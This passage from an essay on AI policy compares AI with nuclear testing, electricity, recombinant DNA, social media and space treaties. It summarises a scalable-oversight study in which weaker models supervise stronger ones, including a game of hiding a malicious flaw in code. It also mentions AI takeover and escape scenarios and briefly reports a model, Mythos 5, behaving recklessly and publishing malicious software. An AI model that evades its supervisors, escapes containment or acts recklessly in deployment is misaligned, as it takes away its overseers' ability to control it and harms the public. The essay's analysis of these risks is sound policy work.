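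A new AI ability is easy to control only for a short time. When a company finds that its newest model can break into computer networks, it can still keep the weights private and limit who uses the model. If models with published weights are on average seven months behind, this period lasts about seven months. Huang's advice not to ship an unready product applies during this period, but it protects the public only from faults the company has already found. Anthropic's checks before release, for example, did not show how reckless Mythos 5 could be.

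Controls adopted late can still work. The fallout from Castle Bravo made the effects of nuclear testing obvious in 1954, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both deeply committed to it. They and Britain still agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere. But France kept testing there until 1974 and China until 1980, and nobody could remove the fallout already released.

Collingridge advised people to favour technologies whose faults they can discover quickly and correct easily. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. His advice supports releasing an AI model in stages, with the weights kept private at first. Users would lose some of the advantages of open models for a while, but the company could change the model if it behaved unexpectedly.

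### Multiplying the odds by the people

The size of a possible disaster and its probability are often combined in a single number:

expected deaths = probability × number of people who would die

In 1945 about 2.3 billion people were alive. If the Trinity test had really carried the three-in-a-million chance of burning the atmosphere that Pearl Buck's doubtful story gives as Arthur Compton's limit, the expected deaths would have been

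0.000003 × 2.3 billion ≈ 7,000

About 8.3 billion people are alive now. If there is a 1% chance that AI kills all of them, the expected deaths are

0.01 × 8.3 billion = 83 million

The second figure is about 12,000 times as large as the first. Population growth explains a factor of less than four, and the rest comes from the choice of probability.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths |
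|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 3 in a million | 25,000 |
| 0.1% | 8.3 million |
| 1% | 83 million |
| 10% | 830 million |

People who disagree about the probability will therefore also disagree about the expected deaths, and multiplying doesn't resolve this. A bound like the one physicists calculated on the risk of a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere would resolve it, but no comparable argument rules out any row of this table for AI.

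Someone who wants to use such figures to decide on a slowdown must also count the people whom AI could save. About 60 million people die each year. If AI medicine would prevent 1% of these deaths, delaying it for a year would cost 600,000 lives. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than

600,000 / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.007%

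If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to reduce the chance by about 0.36 percentage points. Both thresholds are low enough that someone who thinks the risk is 10%, and that a year of research could remove a tenth of it, should favour the delay in either case. Anyone who agrees with Huang that the risk is 0% should reject the delay in both cases, because they think there is no risk to remove.

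### Tegmark's Compton constant

In May 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns for limits on advanced AI, told the Guardian that companies building superintelligence should calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of it. His own figure was 90%. He said it was not enough for companies to "feel good about it". He thought that if several companies agreed on a figure, this would create the political will for international safety rules.

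Tegmark and three colleagues at MIT, Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni, had studied part of the problem in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They examined whether a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one, and treated supervision as a game with Elo ratings, which measure the strength of chess players. A player rated d points below the opponent has an expected score of

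1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

At a gap of 400 points this is 1/11, or about 9%. Supervisors may do better or worse than that, because tasks differ in how much they favour the side that checks over the side that cheats. The team had language models play four games, including debate and hiding a malicious flaw in a computer program. They then calculated how well a chain of supervisors, each watching a slightly stronger system, would work. With 400 points between the weakest supervisor and the strongest system, supervision would succeed about 52% of the time in the best game and about 9% in the worst.

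These results are a good reason not to rely on weaker AI systems to supervise much stronger ones. Concluding from them that there is a 90% chance of losing control of the world requires many more assumptions. The games would have to resemble real supervision, and the trend would have to continue for systems far stronger than any the team tested. A single failure would also have to be enough for the AI to escape, with no other safeguard to stop it. The physicists' work on ignition relied on laws about energy that apply to everything, including air, but no accepted theory connects a model's score in a game, or any other measurement of it, to the probability of losing control.

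An earlier attempt shows how much depends on judgement. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the path to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. He estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

The first factor is the chance that powerful AI agents become feasible, and the third is the chance that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Reviewers of the report who followed the same steps gave estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%. If the catastrophe killed everyone, which Carlsmith does not assume, those estimates would imply from about 1,700 to more than six billion expected deaths.

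A company asked for its Compton constant would have the same freedom, and a commercial reason to choose low numbers. Still, the exercise could be useful because the company would have to write down the steps. In 1975 a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen published a study of American nuclear reactors that combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. They estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty of such figures. But the team had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed much of the danger. Both played a part at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when a valve stuck open, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted.

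## What other technologies suggest instead

People have compared AI to many things besides nuclear weapons. *AI is Like…*, a 2023 survey by Matthijs Maas from the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 comparisons. Maas sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or what side effects it has. He puts nuclear weapons under uses, a few rows from electricity and fire.

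Maas's main point is that each comparison favours certain policies, because it draws attention to some problems and away from others. Officials who think of AI as a product will turn to product safety law, which does little about dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model. If they think of it as a strategic asset like the bomb, they will worry about rival states. If they call it the new electricity, they will ask who gets to use it and who gets the money. Maas also describes how the American military came to treat the internet as "cyberspace", a place to fight, like land, sea, air and space. This helped give the military a larger role in network security and led to the creation of US Cyber Command.

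A comparison used to support a prediction can fail, as Thomas Reid's did when he inferred that other planets had inhabitants. Maas thinks a comparison cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, which is fair if someone is only describing AI.

Experiments on whether metaphors change people's minds have had mixed results. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read about crime in an invented city. Those who read that crime was a "beast" were about 18 percentage points more likely to propose policing and punishment than those who read that it was a "virus". But most people in both groups preferred such measures, according to the Institute for Law & AI survey. A Dutch team ran four similar experiments in 2014 and found no effect.

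The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about an AI arms race on 2,000 Americans in June 2018. Participants read a nationalistic message, a warning that an arms race could lead to war, an appeal to common humanity, or, in the control group, none of these. They then rated how much they agreed with spending more on military AI to keep up with China, and with cooperating with China to avoid an arms race. The warning about war lowered agreement with the spending by 27% compared with the control group, where agreement was already weak. The messages otherwise changed little. Talk of an arms race can therefore make people less keen on racing, at least if it mentions the dangers, but the study tested only this part of the nuclear comparison.

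*From tools to thieves* (2025) studies the metaphors that members of the public choose for themselves, because people often struggle to put their views of a complex technology into words. This is a good way to find out what people think, but it cannot show that a metaphor causes an opinion, since someone may call AI a thief because they already distrust it.

### Steam and electricity

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769 as a way to save fuel, and his first customers mostly used it to pump water out of mines. Nobody at the time could have foreseen that burning coal would warm the planet. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius first calculated the effect in 1896, and he expected it to make life more pleasant for people in cold countries.

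Boilers were a more obvious danger. By one official count, explosions on American steamboats killed more than 2,000 people between 1816 and 1848. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, which required inspectors to pressure-test boilers and license the engineers who ran them. Private bodies set some of the safety rules for electricity. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes how Underwriters Laboratories began certifying products in the 1890s, and how building codes, insurers and shops made its approval practically compulsory.

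AI resembles steam and electricity because people can use it for almost anything. Dwarkesh Patel used this comparison in March 2026, after the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The writer Ben Thompson argued that if a private company built nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have every reason to destroy that company. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a similar point: "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise."

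In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Patel replies that a bomb does one thing, whereas AI is more like industrialisation, and that free countries did not let their governments seize any factory they liked. He also points out that several companies can build frontier models, so the government could have hired another. Industrialisation brought aerial bombing and chemical weapons, and he says societies dealt with them by restricting those particular weapons. He would therefore ban destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and leave the rest of the technology alone.

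Patel also wants laws on how governments themselves use AI. His example is the 100 million security cameras in the United States. If an AI model looked at one frame from each camera every ten seconds, it would process about 3.15 million frames per camera per year. At 1,000 tokens a frame and 10 cents per million tokens, this would cost

10⁸ × 3.15 × 10⁶ × 1,000 × $0.10 / 10⁶ ≈ $32 billion

Patel expects the price to fall tenfold each year, to about $300 million in two years. Some surveillance of this kind is already legal, and only the expense has prevented it.

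His argument has two weaknesses. First, he counts nuclear weapons among the products of industrialisation, but governments restricted who could have nuclear material as well as banning certain uses of the weapons. Inspectors also examined steamboat boilers to prevent explosions, so the industrial precedent includes some control of equipment. Second, a ban on uses works only on people who choose those uses, and nobody at Anthropic chose to have Mythos 5 publish malicious software.

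The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller case for the industrial precedent in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and the adoption of those products by businesses and individuals. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

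Electricity is the classic example of such a delay. Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and about half by 1920. The economic historian Paul David explained that many owners had first replaced one big steam engine with one big motor, which turned the same shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory.

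In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. But they see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic measures. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society resilient to accidents and attacks. They argue that if AI is normal, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse.

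AI's rapid progress since they wrote this does not by itself refute them, because their prediction of slow change is mainly about adoption, and most American businesses had still not adopted AI by the end of 2026. ChatGPT gained 100 million users within months, as Klyman and Piliero note, whereas electricity took more than forty years to reach half of American homes. But opening an account is much easier than wiring a house, and reorganising a company is slower than either. In November, Lee Vinsel's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) described people's adoption of generative AI as so normal that it was boring.

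Slow adoption offers little protection against harms that need only one user. A single group of attackers with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra could do great damage before most companies had decided whether to buy it. Paul Christiano's takeover scenario requires no outside users. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, thinks the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example because AI systems start to build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. METR's estimate of how much AI is already speeding up Anthropic's work suggests that he should be somewhat more worried.

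In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the whole disagreement depends on whether AI will keep gaining abilities until it can do everything people can. That is roughly true of jobs but less true of weapons, because an AI could be dangerous long before it could do everything.

Even if the industrial precedent fits, it need not be reassuring. People usually focus on the workers, who eventually found new jobs, but Ferguson quotes the historian Matthew Lowenstein, who considers the horses instead. The United States had about 20 million farm horses in the 1910s and 1.6 million in 1974, a fall of 92%. Lowenstein thinks powerful AI could replace people in less than a decade. Unlike horses, people have property and political power, which is an important difference as long as they keep both.

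### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned to object that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years, researchers had found an easy way to combine DNA from different species. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments of this kind, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

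About 150 people, most of them biologists, met the following February at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume the research under safety rules. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required more secure laboratories, and scientists agreed not to do the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

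For some experiments, the guidelines required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. No more than one in 100 million could be able to keep the new DNA alive there. A flask with 10¹¹ bacteria could still contain

10¹¹ × 10⁻⁸ = 1,000

that did, so this was not perfect safety. But researchers could measure it. AI developers have no comparable test of how likely a model is to cause harm if it gets out.

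The biologists overestimated the danger they were most worried about. This research has caused no known epidemic, and the NIH began to relax its rules within a few years. They also left deliberate misuse off the agenda at Asilomar, while the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme to develop weapons using genetic engineering.

With AI, as with this research, something made in a laboratory could copy itself outside. The relevant difference is money, because the scientists stopped before there was an industry and the NIH could withdraw their grants if they broke the rules. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, but no leading company stopped.

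The 1974 pause also covered only a few kinds of experiment. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to pause particular training runs or tests until developers agreed how to contain them. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from the rules for research that makes viruses more dangerous, so that companies would have to assess a new model's risks in a secure facility before releasing it. A properly sealed facility would have prevented the four incidents at Anthropic.

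### Social media

Social media companies never held a conference like Asilomar. Facebook started in 2004 and had more than two billion users by 2018, when United Nations investigators concluded that people in Myanmar had used it to spread hatred against the Rohingya minority. Facebook's makers seem to have thought little about such uses in advance. Chris Wetherell, who led the team that built Twitter's retweet button in 2009, said in 2019 that releasing it had been like handing a loaded weapon to a four-year-old.

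Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms its ordinary users. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks. The participants became slightly happier, by 0.09 of a standard deviation, and knew less about the news. Researchers can learn little from a month's break about the effects of growing up with Facebook, and by 2018 it was hard to find teenagers who had grown up without it. In December 2025, almost 22 years after Facebook began, Australia became the first country to keep children under 16 off the main platforms.

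Like social media, chatbots have gained a huge number of users before anyone could know their long-term effects, and the companies hold most of the evidence. That precedent suggests giving outside researchers access to data from the start and comparing users with non-users while many people still don't use chatbots.

The internet's history also suggests deciding early who is liable. An American law of 1996 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users write, but a chatbot writes its own answers. The Institute for Law & AI survey explains that the law may still cover chatbots if courts treat them like search engines. If courts treat the company as the author, it will be liable for false statements, which would make chatbots much less profitable.

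### Ships and satellites

On two successive days in May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan. Neither country was going to give up its navy, but in 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, promising not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, to signal dangerous manoeuvres in advance, and to meet regularly to go over complaints. The agreement did not end such incidents, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

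Klyman and Piliero like this model because it limits what states do rather than what they have, so it does not go out of date when the technology changes. They suggest that countries could warn each other of dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs.

They also recommend the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which lets countries build rockets and satellites but bans them from putting nuclear weapons in orbit. The negotiators foresaw that danger and agreed on the ban before any country had put such weapons there, so nobody had to give anything up. But they did not foresee everything. The Soviet Union developed a missile that could send a nuclear warhead partway round the Earth and bring it down before it completed an orbit, which was arguably legal. Maas cites this as an example of a rule whose wording no longer matches its purpose. An AI treaty that covered only models trained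 with more than a fixed amount of computing power would probably have the same problem, because developers need less computing power each year to reach the same ability.

The Outer Space Treaty makes countries responsible for what their private companies do in space, and a related agreement makes them pay for damage. In January 1978, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor fell on northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. A similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to supervise their AI companies, even if nobody had ordered a model to cause the harm.

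The main difficulty is that the victim of a cyberattack may not know who was behind it, whereas two captains can both see a collision. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal companies' secrets by hacking. Within a few years, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

### Two defences of darker precedents

Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), writing in Foreign Policy, thinks people are too quick to compare AI with the Industrial Revolution or electricity. He prefers the comparison with nuclear weapons, because both pose risks to the whole system and require coordination. He also sees the same brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions in the early years of both technologies.

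The need for coordination is a good reason to study nuclear history, since rival countries can endanger each other with AI as they can with bombs. Speculation is a poor reason to prefer nuclear history to that of other technologies, because investors speculated at least as wildly in British railways in the 1840s. Weak institutions aren't much of a reason either, since Congress took decades to act seriously on boiler explosions.

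Ferguson compares the competition between the United States and China to the nuclear arms race, and the competition between American AI companies to the mafia families' fight over the narcotics trade in the 1950s and 1960s. He thinks regulators can restrain the companies about as well as the FBI could restrain the mafia then. He wants the companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and he wants the two governments to stop models as capable as Mythos Preview from spreading.

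Separating the two races is sensible, because they need different remedies. But the history of narcotics gives little support to Ferguson's plan for the companies. Governments banned the sale of heroin and cocaine to the public, and criminals supplied them instead. With AI, people could turn to models with published weights. Ferguson wrote in June, and by September one such model, from Zhipu, reportedly matched Mythos Preview at building cyberattack tools. A ban on spreading models would now have to start with more capable ones.

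He also argues that China should want an agreement now because it is behind. Yet he accepts that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its missiles until it had caught up. That precedent suggests that China may also wait.

Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objects to looking for precedents at all. He thinks uncertain people choose a story with a comforting end, such as the defeat of fascism or rivals managing the nuclear arms race, and then underestimate how new their own situation is. This is a good reason to include precedents that ended badly, such as that of the horses, but not to give up precedents altogether. Someone who refuses to use any will still have expectations about AI and will find it harder to say where they came from.

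### Using several precedents at once

| Precedent | What people foresaw | Shared with AI | Relevant difference | Policy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and electricity | Some early uses, but not climate change | Uses across the whole economy | AI may speed up its own development | Regulate dangerous uses and inspect dangerous equipment |
| Recombinant DNA | An epidemic that never came, but not secret weapons work | Could copy itself outside the laboratory | Companies and investors would lose money | Pause the riskiest work until there are rules for containing it |
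| Social media | Very little of the harm | Mass use before the effects are known | Chatbots write their own content | Study users early and settle liability |
| Ships and satellites | Collisions and bombs in orbit, but not every loophole | Rivals will not give it up | Harder to see who did what | Limit conduct, report incidents and make states responsible |

*Analysis of key AI analogies* compares seven candidates, including electricity and nuclear fission, and warns that no precedent closely matches AI across the more than fifty features that matter for governing it. Each precedent is useful for a different danger, so averaging the rows of the table would not help. It is better to start with one danger and use only the precedents where harm came about in a similar way. Recombinant DNA is more useful than social media for thinking about a model that might escape from a test, but social media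 is more useful for thinking about a chatbot's effects on teenagers.

If several of these precedents support the same policy, that is better evidence than one, provided they support it for different reasons. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a policy will work for AI, and each of three precedents is 1.5 times as likely to look as it does if the policy will work as if it won't. If the three are independent, the odds become

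1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 to 1

or about 77%. If all three really depend on the same reason, they count only once, and the odds are 1.5 to 1, or 60%. (The 1.5 is invented.)

When precedents conflict, it helps to find the fact that explains the difference and check whether it applies to AI. Electricity suggests letting everyone have the technology and repairing faults as they appear, while recombinant DNA suggests containing it first. The difference is that an escaped microbe can multiply, while a faulty lamp can burn down a house but cannot make more lamps. A model with private weights is closer to the lamp, unless it can copy itself elsewhere, but once its weights are public, the rules for microbes are the better guide.
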